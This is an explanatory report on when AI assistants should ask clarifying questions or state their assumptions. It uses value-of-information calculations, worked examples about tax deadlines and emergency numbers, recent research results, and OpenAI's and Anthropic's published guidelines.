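*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) uses expected utility to decide when software should interrupt people. Horvitz's program, LookOut, read the e-mail a user had opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Each option had one utility if the user wanted a meeting and another if they didn't. LookOut weighted these by their probabilities and chose the option with the highest average. The result is two probability thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one,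 asks between the two, and acts above the higher one.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, adapted the approach to language models. The assistant starts with a belief b, which gives a probability to each thing the user might mean. For a locale-ambiguous question, each possible meaning θ is a country. U(θ, a) is the utility of reply a if the user means θ. The expected utility of a reply is the average over all the possible meanings:

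EU(a | b) = sum over θ of [b(θ) × U(θ, a)]

The value of acting now is the expected utility of the best reply available:

V(b) = the highest EU(a | b) among the possible replies

If the assistant asks question q instead, each possible answer y would change its belief to a new one, b_y, and perhaps change the best reply as well. The expected value after the answer weights each case by how likely that answer is:

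V_post(b, q) = sum over y of [P(y | q, b) × V(b_y)]

The value of information is the difference, and the net value subtracts c, the cost of the question to the user:

VoI(q) = V_post(b, q) − V(b)

NetVoI(q) = VoI(q) − c

The assistant calculates the net value of several candidate questions. If any value is positive, it asks the question with the highest one, updates its belief based on the answer, and repeats the calculation. Otherwise, it replies.

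Setting aside the burden on the user, an assistant with accurate beliefs can't expect to do worse by asking, because it could ignore the answer and reply as it would have anyway. But a question has no information value if the answer wouldn't change the assistant's later choices, as Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants that take the initiative.

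Whether to ask depends on the chance that the answer is right, which can be much higher than the chance that the assistant has guessed the right country. An assistant that can't tell whether a user is American or Canadian has no reason to ask before saying when the tax year ends, since the date is the same in both countries, but it does before giving the filing deadline, which differs.

### A worked example

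The probabilities and utilities in this example are illustrative. Someone asks in English when their tax return is due. They spell "color" the American way, and the assistant is 70% sure that they need the American answer. A right answer has a utility of 1 and a wrong one −4, because a British user who trusts the American date will miss the 31 January deadline for online returns and pay a penalty. Asking a clarifying question reduces the utility by 0.1, and the assistant gives the right date once it knows the country.

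Silent guess = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5

Clarifying question = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

The value of a stated assumption also depends on what users do when the assumption is wrong. Suppose that 90% of them notice the mismatch and write back, which costs them 0.2, and that the other 10% act on the wrong date:

Stated assumption = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × [0.9 × (1 − 0.2) + 0.1 × (−4)] = 0.80

Suppose the same person asks what size printer paper to buy. Americans use Letter and most other countries use A4, but buying the wrong paper is only a nuisance, so a wrong answer is worth −0.2.

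| Reply | Tax deadline (wrong answer worth −4) | Printer paper (wrong answer worth −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | −0.50 | 0.64 |
| Stated assumption | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Clarifying question | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Asking is best for the tax deadline. For printer paper, stating the assumption beats asking by 0.01, which is too little to matter. Guessing silently is worst in both cases. If naming the country is no burden to the reader, stating the assumption is better than guessing silently whenever some users would notice the mistake and writing back is less trouble than living with it.

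The formula's result depends on which replies the assistant considers. If the silent guess is the only alternative to asking about the tax deadline, V(b) is −0.5 and the question has a net value of 1 − (−0.5) − 0.1 = 1.4. If the assistant also considers answering with a stated assumption, V(b) is 0.80 and the net value falls to 0.10. For printer paper, adding this option lowers the net value from 0.26 to −0.01, so the assistant should no longer ask. A developer who leaves out the stated assumption will build an assistant that asks too often.

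### What changes the choice

The assistant should ask more readily when it is less sure and when a mistake would be worse. The table shows how sure it would have to be before it stopped asking, with the other numbers unchanged.

| | Tax deadline | Printer paper |
|---|---|---|
| Guess silently instead of asking | Above 98% | Above 92% |
| State an assumption instead of asking | Above 85% | Above 67% |

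No single confidence threshold suits both questions. Tang and colleagues argue more generally that a fixed threshold is reliable only when the stakes and the other features of each action stay the same.

When mistakes are serious, the choice between stating an assumption and asking depends heavily on the share of users who would notice a wrong assumption. For the tax deadline, stating the assumption is better only if more than 97% would notice, compared with 87% for printer paper. An assistant can probably raise that share by following the American deadline with "If you file somewhere else, tell me which country."

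Whether to ask also depends on how much the question inconveniences the user. If the inconvenience of being asked about the tax deadline were 0.25, perhaps because the user was talking to the assistant while driving, asking would be worth 0.75, and answering with a stated assumption would be better.

A multi-country answer may do better than either. Suppose a list of deadlines includes the user's country 90% of the time, costs 0.05 to read, and leaves everyone else to write back at a cost of 0.2:

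Multi-country answer = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) − 0.05 = 0.93

This is higher than any value in the earlier table. If the user had asked how to appeal a tax bill and having to read the list reduced its value by 0.3, the list would be worth only 0.68, and the assistant should ask.

Sometimes the assistant can give part of the answer without choosing between interpretations. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when a program is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't identify the day an e-mail referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user pick. An assistant could likewise give general advice on appealing a tax bill, such as keeping the notice and checking the time limit, and ask for the country before explaining the procedure.

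### When there is no time to wait

Someone who asks which number to call because their father has collapsed can't spare the time for a normal exchange. Suppose the penalty for waiting for another message is 2 instead of 0.1 or 0.2, whether the assistant asks first or the user has to correct it. The guess still has a 70% chance of being right, a wrong number is still worth −4, and the list has the same coverage and reading penalty as before.

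| Reply | Value in an emergency |
|---|---|
| Clarifying question | −1.00 |
| Silent guess | −0.50 |
| Stated assumption | 0.31 |
| Multi-country answer | 0.75 |

Replying with only a question about the user's country was best for taxes, but it is the worst reply in an emergency. The assistant should immediately give the emergency numbers for the most likely countries, each labeled with its country, and ask "Which country are you in?" underneath. The user can call before answering, and the answer will help if they then need a poisons line or a hospital. If the product supplies a location, that country's number should come first. The list has to be short because a frightened person won't search through forty countries.

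In Horvitz's model, the harm from failing to act grows as a user becomes more rushed, so the probability needed to justify acting falls.

Before a long task, by contrast, an assistant should ask. If it is going to spend an hour drafting an employment contract, a question at the start takes the user a few seconds and could avoid having to redo the whole draft. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly a missing detail becomes less useful as work proceeds. The researchers removed a necessary detail from the instructions for 84 task variants and gave it to AI agents at different points in the work.

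On one set of tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. The figure was 78% when they learned it a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths. Learning missing details about the input data helped until about halfway through. Some of these groups were small, and none of the missing details was specifically a country. The country of an employment contract is probably more like a goal than a detail about the input data, because nearly every clause depends on it.

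Agents that could decide for themselves when to ask about a missing goal asked too late. GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through the task on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked halfway through.

### Does the rule work in practice?

Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the quantities in the formulas. Each model listed probabilities for what the user might want, proposed questions with a fixed set of answers, predicted how the user would reply, and re-estimated the probabilities for each possible reply. Neither model needed extra training.

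They tested this on four tasks. In a game of 20 Questions, the model had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess was worth 1. In a medical version, it had to choose among 15 conditions, using real conversations between doctors and patients, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. The other tasks were recommending a flight to someone with unknown preferences and buying a product from a vague description. They compared the rule with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop asking, and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. For the fixed number and the threshold, they tried several settings and used the best.

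Dong and colleagues report that the value-of-information rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With the rule, GPT-4.1 correctly diagnosed 78% of the medical cases after an average of eight questions, the same accuracy as when it always asked ten. The 18 conditions seem to include some where the rule scored slightly below the best alternative. On the shopping task with the higher penalty per question, for example, GPT-4.1 scored 0.52 with the rule and 0.54 when it asked nothing.

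Two conversations show how the stakes affect when a model following the rule stops asking questions. In a medical case, stopping at 90% confidence would have led to a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions. Under the rule, the model asked thirteen questions and correctly diagnosed constipation. In an animal guessing game, it stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed alpaca, though it was only 55% confident. Reaching 90% would have taken 17 questions. Dong and colleagues chose these conversations to illustrate the method, so the examples don't show how often it helps.

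The rule did worst when the penalty for each question was high. With Gemini on the two guessing tasks, it beat the best alternative by 1.36 points when the penalty was 0.05 per question. At 0.10 it lost by 0.90 points, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0. Following a correct calculation should never do worse on average than asking nothing, because that option is always open. Gemini's estimates of how much its questions would help must have been too high.

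### Relying on the user to correct a mistake

The formulas of Dong and colleagues treat a reply as the end of the conversation. A stated assumption is useful precisely because the conversation can continue. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a method called REVOIR that includes the user's possible correction in the value of answering. In simplified form:

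value of acting = expected reward of the reply + P(correction) × (expected reward of the revised reply − cost of the correction)

value of asking = expected value of acting after the answer − cost of the question − cost of the answer

REVOIR asks only if asking has a higher value than not asking. In its question-answering test, messages had no penalty up to a set number of words, and beyond that the penalty rose steadily with length.

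That test, CondAmbigQA, consists of questions with several possible meanings. For example, the answer to "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" depends on which film or television version the user means. A language model played a user who had one meaning in mind, and another model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. In one version of the test, the assistant's answer ended the conversation, and in the other, the user could correct it. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with REVOIR and the uncertainty-reducing method both given the same medium word budget.

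| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions + corrections, when allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.49 | | |
| Standard prompting, with reasoning before each step | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Ask to reduce uncertainty | 6.9 | 0.52 | 6.8 + 1.3 | 0.57 |
| REVOIR | 4.4 | 0.55 | 2.2 + 1.3 | 0.57 |

When users could correct mistakes, the three interactive methods scored the same, but REVOIR needed far fewer exchanges. It halved its questions and relied on corrections for the rest, while the others asked about as many questions as before, or more. At the smallest budget, however, REVOIR's total rose slightly, from 1.9 questions to 2.2 questions and corrections combined.

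In the other task, ADAPT, an assistant prepared meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model that earlier researchers trained for this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52%, almost the same as a method that always asked, but it asked only one eleventh as many questions.

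Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested whether ordinary reasoning would lead a model to the same decisions. They ran GPT-5.4-mini with standard prompts at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its scores improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers infer that the models used the extra reasoning to write a better answer, not to decide whether to ask. All the reasoning models tested were smaller, cheaper versions, so the largest ones may behave differently.

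When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered directly with more than minimal reasoning, it surprisingly outscored every method that asked questions. Its replies were long and often covered several meanings, as when it listed four different Santas with their years. This result gives some support to multi-country answers, but the scoring didn't penalize length, and a real user would have had to search the list for the right one.

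### Where the numbers come from

The rule needs probabilities, and a language model may estimate them badly. Dong and colleagues found that their models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for medical diagnoses. REVOIR used only five possible meanings at a time on the question-answering test, and a question in Spanish could concern far more countries. If the user's country isn't among the possibilities, the model can't sensibly estimate the value of asking about it. A developer could supply better starting probabilities from data on who uses the product.

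Overconfidence does less damage if the assistant states its assumption. Suppose the model in the tax example assigns 99% probability to its guess when it should assign 70%. If it can only guess silently or ask, it will guess, and the reply's real value will be −0.5. If it can also state its assumption, it will do that instead, and the real value will be 0.80, only 0.10 less than asking.

These calculations also take a lot of computation. With Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR used between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens per conversation, compared with 2,600 for standard prompting. That would be hard to justify for a question about printer paper. Horvitz noted that designers can skip the calculation by setting thresholds directly. A developer could do this for broad groups of questions, such as emergencies, legal deadlines and shopping.

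The burden of answering a question depends on the person and the question. Dong and colleagues treated every question in a conversation as equally burdensome, which they describe as a simplification. Someone typing on a phone with a cracked screen will mind a question more than someone at a desk. LookOut let users set the utilities or thresholds themselves.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of questions an assistant asks can be a misleading measure of how much time they take. In the experiment, 76 people described a picture to an assistant, which could ask questions before trying to recreate it. People could stop answering at any time. They answered an average of 2.8 questions per round with a model trained to ask more useful questions, compared with 4.9 with the untrained model. The trained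 model's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, yet a round took 440 seconds instead of 534 and the pictures were closer to the original. A question like "Which country do you pay tax in?" is short and easy, so it probably takes much less time than the average question in any of these experiments.

The least certain number in the worked example is the 90% of users who notice a wrong assumption. REVOIR avoids estimating this number on CondAmbigQA by setting the chance of a correction at 1 minus the probability of the most likely meaning. For a model that is 70% sure, that chance is 30%, which implies that users catch every mistake. REVOIR's rewards also never fall below 0, so a wrong answer that the user accepts counts as unhelpful but not harmful. With these two simplifications, stating an assumption about the tax deadline would be worth 0.7 + 0.3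 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.94, and the assistant would not ask.

Real users are less reliable than the simulated users in REVOIR's tests, who always knew what they had meant, even in a version where they sometimes dismissed the assistant's questions. People who read the same conversations would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Six of those 10 looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant.

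A pilot study in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found even lower rates. It gave 21 people recommendations for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat. Only 6 noticed a recommendation that broke one of their stated requirements, and only 1 noticed a factual error. If 6 in 21 users noticed a wrong country, stating the assumption would be worth −0.09 for the tax deadline and 0.73 for printer paper, well below asking in both cases. The true rate for noticing a wrong country is probably far higher, because a country named at the start of a reply is much easier to spot than a broken requirement inside a paragraph, but none of these studies measured it.

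Asking clarifying questions can make users less likely to catch errors in the answer. In the main experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 180 people each considered three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement. Half the participants first answered two clarifying questions. This group was more satisfied and felt better understood, but spent less time checking and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept an error about something a question had covered. A user who has just answered "the UK" may therefore check the British deadline less closely. Even after asking, the assistant should say which country and tax year the deadline is for.

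When an answer names the country it applies to, even a newcomer to Leeds can reject an American date, but this is less likely to help the consultant in Madrid. If she reads "In Spain, the tax year ends on 31 December", the country matches her location, and she may not know that she still files in Britain after three weeks' work in Spain. Asking where she pays tax might not help either, if she assumes that the answer is Spain. It would be better to ask her where she normally lives and how long she will be away, though this takes longer to answer and most people who ask about the tax year don't need it.

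## What do developers' published rules tell models to do?

Few people who ask about the tax year need a detailed clarifying question, but a model often can't tell who does, so developers choose a default for everyone. OpenAI has published detailed rules, with examples, on when its models should ask for clarification. Anthropic gives Claude broader instructions on how to interpret a request.

### OpenAI's general rule

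The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company intends its models to behave, has a section on uncertainty, assumptions and clarifying questions. The model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, much as in the decision rule above. It should first look for the missing detail in the conversation, in files or on the web. If it is still unsure, it should usually "take a stab at fulfilling the request" and tell the user what information would improve the answer. The exceptions are cases where the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear to attempt.

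OpenAI (2024) released the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024, and it already included a rule to ask clarifying questions when necessary. Two newer versions are dated 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes on teenagers, false premises and the model's limits, but none to the rule on asking, though both updates also included minor edits that the notes don't describe.

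Every rule in the document has a level of authority. The rule on asking is a "guideline", the lowest level, so a user or developer can override it implicitly. For example, a system prompt that calls for one-line answers might stop the model from asking.

The rule against misleading users is one level higher, and only an explicit instruction can override it. It forbids deliberately withholding information that would materially change what the user understands. A model arguably breaks this rule if it knowingly assumes the United States and replies only "31 December", but not if it never noticed the ambiguity, because then it withheld nothing on purpose. If a developer demands a single answer, the model can still name the country, since "In the United States, 31 December" is a single answer.

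### Worked examples

OpenAI illustrates the guideline with sample replies, some marked as compliant and others as violations.

| Request | Compliant reply | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and invites the user to say if they meant another Rochester | Asks whether the user means New York or Minnesota |
| The roster of "the giants" | Asks which of three teams the user means | Gives the San Francisco Giants' roster |
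| The same request, when the assistant remembers that the user is a San Francisco Giants fan | Gives the San Francisco Giants' roster | |
| A Valentine's card for a husband | Asks about the tone and any special memories | Writes a generic card |
| Python code to translate into JavaScript, with only code as the output | Assumes the code will run in Node.js and says so in a comment inside the code | Asks where the code will run |
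| What a pill is for, with a blurry photo of the bottle | Asks for the name of the medicine | Says it looks like ibuprofen |

None of these examples involves a law or public rule that changes at a border. The tax question is most like the one about Rochester, so the assistant would give the person in Leeds the American date, label it as American, and invite them to correct it. If the assistant remembered that they have a landlord in Leeds, it should give the British date, just as it gives the fan the San Francisco roster.

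It is less clear whether a missed tax deadline would be serious enough to justify asking first. The guideline's examples of serious mistakes involve a financial transaction and a text meant for the user's spouse that goes to an ex. In both, the assistant itself does something irreversible, whereas the harm from a wrong tax deadline comes later, when the user relies on what the assistant wrote.

### Are Rochester and the Giants consistent?

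OpenAI rejects the Giants reply for "Guessing without any context", yet it requires a guess about Rochester, where the assistant has no context either. The two examples are consistent only if users are much more likely to mean one Rochester than the others, and no Giants team stands out in the same way.

That is plausible, though population alone doesn't establish it. Rochester in New York has about 210,000 people, Rochester in Minnesota about 120,000 and Rochester in England about 60,000. If questions followed population, New York would be the right guess 54% of the time. Using the earlier figures for printer paper, stating an assumption is better than asking only if the guess is right more than 67% of the time. The New York city has two well-known universities, the University of Rochester and the Rochester Institute of Technology, which probably raise its share of questions about colleges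 above that threshold. The San Francisco baseball team and the New York football team both have national followings, so neither is a safe guess.

The rejected Giants reply names the team, so a New York fan would spot the mistake, but unlike the Rochester reply, it doesn't invite a correction. The examples don't show whether inviting one would have made the guess acceptable. OpenAI would also accept an answer covering every Giants team, but three full rosters would be a lot to read.

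When the model assumes "Rochester" means the city in New York, a user in Minnesota has to send one extra message to correct it. That is a small burden, but it always falls on users in Minnesota rather than those in New York. The model could avoid this by using location data or memory, since the guideline tells it to use context before it guesses. The reply should still say which Rochester it means, because someone in Minnesota may be looking at universities in New York.

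A user in Rochester, England, would have to answer "neither" even to the clarifying question that OpenAI rejects, because it offers only New York and Minnesota. After the user corrects the city, the assistant may still list the wrong kind of institution, because "college" in Britain often means a place where people study from the age of 16, before university. The question about the Giants does include an option outside the United States, Tokyo's Yomiuri Giants.

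### Location, language and culture

OpenAI refers to the user's location most directly in its rules on mental health, where it wants crisis resources to be "ideally tailored to the user's location". In one sample reply to a person asking about suicide, the assistant gives 988 as the US crisis line and tells people elsewhere to check with their local health services.

The label keeps a reader in Leeds from mistaking 988 for a British number. But the reply leaves that reader to search for help during a crisis, and it doesn't tell Canadians that 988 works for them too. A link to Find A Helpline, the directory OpenAI already uses for people outside the United States, would be more useful. In a sample reply about a gas leak, the assistant recommends contacting "local emergency services" and gives no number. That advice is correct in every country, but a newcomer may not know what to dial.

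In another pair of OpenAI's examples, a user who has said they are in the United States asks in English whether all lives matter. The assistant agrees and adds that people who reject the Black Lives Matter movement have used the phrase. When a user without that background asks the same question in Korean, the assistant just agrees. OpenAI attributes the difference to the context of the conversation, so an English speaker who hadn't mentioned the United States shouldn't get the extra explanation either. In LocQA, models added the American answer to a local one, which they would do less often if they treated facts the same way.

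OpenAI also warns against inferring too much from appearance. In one example, a user wearing traditional dress on video asks for dinner recipes. OpenAI says the assistant should ask which cuisines or ingredients they like, and calls choosing recipes to match their clothes "presumptuous and potentially offensive". Clothing is weak evidence of what someone wants for dinner, and the user can easily state a preference.

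An American default also appears in an example OpenAI uses to show that the assistant shouldn't comment on a user's style. The example includes a weather report with "a high of 75 degrees", which makes sense only in Fahrenheit, though the unit isn't stated. Fahrenheit is right if the user is in the United States, but the example doesn't include the user's location.

### When nobody is there to answer

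OpenAI encourages clarifying questions only in interactive settings, where a person can answer them. If the output goes to a program, the model should keep to the requested format and proceed despite some ambiguity.

Suppose a payroll program sends an employee's record to a model to get the end date of the tax year. If the model returns "Which country?", the program may crash or store the question as the date. A model can state an assumption without breaking the format, as in the comment about Node.js. The payroll developer could similarly add a field for the assumed country, or avoid the problem by sending the country with each record. Developers can also give the model a separate function for asking questions. In OpenAI's example, a coding assistant uses one to ask whether "more efficient" code should save time or memory.

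Agents need a different approach because they may act for a long time while the user is away, and some of their actions are hard to undo. OpenAI requires the agent and the user to share an understanding of what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to check. In one example, a user asks for flights from San Francisco, a hotel in London and ground transport. Before booking anything, the agent lists its plan, including a $4,000 budget and an assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks for corrections.

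This puts the questions at the start, which is when learning a missing goal helped most in a study by Gulati and colleagues. An agent drafting an employment contract could include "I'll assume that Irish law applies" in the same list. OpenAI also warns against asking people to confirm trivial actions, because they may get used to approving everything. Sometimes the agent can choose a safer action instead, such as archiving old e-mails rather than deleting them.

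Product updates also affect how much a model asks. In March 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 Thinking, which it said needed "less back and forth". ChatGPT could show the model's plan before the answer so that users could redirect it midway. For example, a British user who saw a plan to check US Internal Revenue Service rules could correct the model before it finished.

Two updates to GPT-5.3 Instant that month aimed to reduce unnecessary caveats and teaser phrases such as "If you want…". The notes don't show whether the updates also affected caveats that specify a country, such as "in the United States", or offers to cover a different Rochester, which resemble the teaser phrases.

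### Claude's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have. It asks Claude to find the "most plausible interpretation" of a request, taking it neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy", for example, may want several words. Claude should also respect standards that people wouldn't think to mention, such as staying in the programming language they are already using. The conventions of the user's country are often standards of this kind.

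Claude can interpret a request correctly and still not know the user's country. "When does the tax year end?" most plausibly means "When does it end where I pay tax?", but Claude may not know where that is.

Anthropic (2023) compared lists of principles for choosing between possible replies. One principle favours the reply that asks for clarification if the model is unsure.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. They make an exception where mistakes are so serious that predictability matters more. Emergency numbers seem to fit that exception. A rule that Claude must always name the country beside an emergency number would be easy to check and would add only a few words. Choosing among the four kinds of reply to a tax question depends on more details, so judgement suits it better.

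OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for more explicit rules. A model "rarely knows the user's full situation", and specific guidance makes its replies to similar prompts more consistent. Outsiders can also check whether the model follows that guidance. Anyone can see that asking "Which Rochester?" breaks OpenAI's guideline, even if they think the guideline is wrong, but two people could easily disagree about which interpretation of a request is the most plausible.

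### Written rules and actual behaviour

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended. OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so training may lag behind it. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it can't cover every situation. Even a model that gives the right replies in training may have learned them for the wrong reasons. For instance, a model might learn to name the city when asked about Rochester but still not name the country when asked about tax.

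*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how well OpenAI's models followed the Model Spec. The test used 596 short conversations written with help from AI models, and GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. OpenAI has since released several stronger models.

These scores are weak evidence about clarifying questions. The conversations cover 225 points, with fewer than three conversations per point on average, and Guo and Wolfe don't report a separate result for the guideline on asking. They also left out agents, for which a wrong assumption can be especially harmful. The grader applies OpenAI's rules, so a model that asked "Which Rochester?" would probably fail even if the user would have preferred to be asked.

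## Do models notice the ambiguity, and why do they seldom ask?

A model can follow OpenAI's guideline on asking only if it recognises that a question is ambiguous. Even then, it may answer without asking. Researchers who measured these two steps separately found that models often call a question ambiguous when told to judge whether it is, but almost never ask for clarification when told to answer it.

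### Judging a question and answering it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real Google searches that annotators checked for ambiguity. Of these questions, 575 had several possible meanings and 425 had one. Su and Cardie sort ambiguities into types, including time ("Who was the president?") and locale ("When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?", because the American and British dates differ).

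The models had to answer each question in one setting and, in another, say whether it was ambiguous. For the third part, GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, read the answers from the first setting and marked those that asked the user for clarification. Su and Cardie ran the tests with and without Wikipedia passages about the question. The table gives the recognition rates from the tests without passages.

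| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
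| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Eight of the ten models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, but none asked about more than 5% of them. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise the ambiguity but don't show it.

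The models detected ambiguity less well than this suggests, because they also called many clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5 14B called 70% of the ambiguous questions and 68% of the clear ones ambiguous, so it barely distinguished between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy averaged across the two groups, at 62%, where guessing would score 50%. AmbigQA's annotators may have missed some ambiguities, in which case a few of these false alarms were correct. But GPT-4o also called 65% of the questions ambiguous after annotators had rewritten them to have only one meaning.

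Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it asked slightly more often about clear questions (5.4%) than about ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked less often but more selectively, seeking clarification on 2.3% of the ambiguous questions and 0.2% of the clear ones.

Su and Cardie probably discouraged asking by telling the models to answer directly. They also counted a reply such as "In the United States, it starts in March" as a direct answer, so their figures don't separate stated assumptions from silent guesses. Still, an additional run suggests a different instruction would have changed little. When they told GPT-4.1 to refuse ambiguous questions, its accuracy on them fell only from 53.2% to 52.0%, whereas frequent refusals would have lowered it much further.

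The Wikipedia passages made most models even less likely to ask. They also lowered GPT-4o's recognition of ambiguous questions from 80% to 62%, while making it better at recognising clear ones. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat relevant text as a sign that a question is answerable. If so, web search could make a model less likely to ask the person in Leeds which country they mean. An Internal Revenue Service page answers "When does the tax year end?" completely, and nothing on it suggests that the reader might be British.

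### Do newer models ask more?

All ten of those models came out in 2025 or earlier. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on AmbigQA without telling them the questions were ambiguous. A simulated user had one meaning of each question in mind and revealed it only if the model asked about it or answered for a different one. Both models usually tried to answer straight away. Only 32% of GPT-5.4's conversations and 31% of Claude's contained no wrong assumption and no repeated or irrelevant question.

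Those percentages are almost exactly what a model that never asks would achieve. Dutta and colleagues turned 1,142 questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each possible meaning. A model that always assumed the same meaning for a given question would satisfy the simulated user in one conversation per question, or 31% of the total. Real users don't divide evenly among the meanings, so a model that assumed the most common one would be right more often with them.

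Telling GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected an ambiguity cut its wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2, and the model repeated a question 1.8 times per conversation. The share of conversations without any of these faults fell to 25%.

Agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, ask more often than that, though their rates vary widely. Gulati and colleagues gave three models office tasks with missing details and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

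*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 48 computer tasks with missing or ambiguous instructions. Each model ran in four harnesses, which are the programs that connect a model to its tools and manage the text it receives. Agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. The rate varied more between harnesses than between models, so a developer may be able to make an assistant ask more without retraining it.

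More reasoning doesn't seem to make models ask more often. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that nearly all models asked fewer questions than programming tasks required, and that letting them reason first improved their code but didn't increase the number of questions. REVOIR's tests of reasoning effort had a similar result.

Models do ask about location when they have to ask something. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) required models to ask a simulated user a question before searching the web. The share of questions about location ranged from 14% for Kimi, a Chinese model, to 50% for Gemini. When a model asked only about the region, the simulated user had no answer 75% to 87% of the time, because the description of its intent included no place. A real person could have named their country, but the missing places also suggest that location was often irrelevant to the request, in which case asking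 about it didn't help.

### Detecting ambiguity from a model's answers

A developer who wants an assistant to ask at the right time needs a way to detect ambiguity. The simplest method is to have the model judge whether each question is ambiguous before answering it, as Su and Cardie did. This takes only one extra request, but an assistant that acted on GPT-4.1's judgements would have asked users to clarify more than half of the clear questions.

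Another method ignores what the model says about the question and looks at whether its answers agree. It has four steps:

1. Send the same question to the model several times, with the randomness in its replies switched on.
2. Group the replies that mean the same thing, so that "31 December" and "the last day of the year" count as one answer.
3. Calculate how evenly the replies are spread across the groups.
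4. Ask the user for clarification if the spread exceeds a chosen threshold.

The usual measure of spread is entropy. If p is the share of replies in a group:

H = −(sum over groups of p × log₂ p)

Entropy is 0 when every reply is the same and rises as the replies become more varied. Here are two invented models, each answering "When does the tax year end?" ten times:

| | 31 December | 5 April | 30 June | Entropy |
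|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no strong default | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.49 |
| Model with a strong US default | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method works for the first model. The second appears completely certain, although the question is just as ambiguous and the model may be able to give the British and Australian dates. Sampling measures how consistent a model's answers are, and they are very consistent when the model always assumes the same country. The method is therefore least likely to detect the ambiguity in the models that most need to ask. Wang and Suresh's single-answer test suggests that such defaults are common in English.

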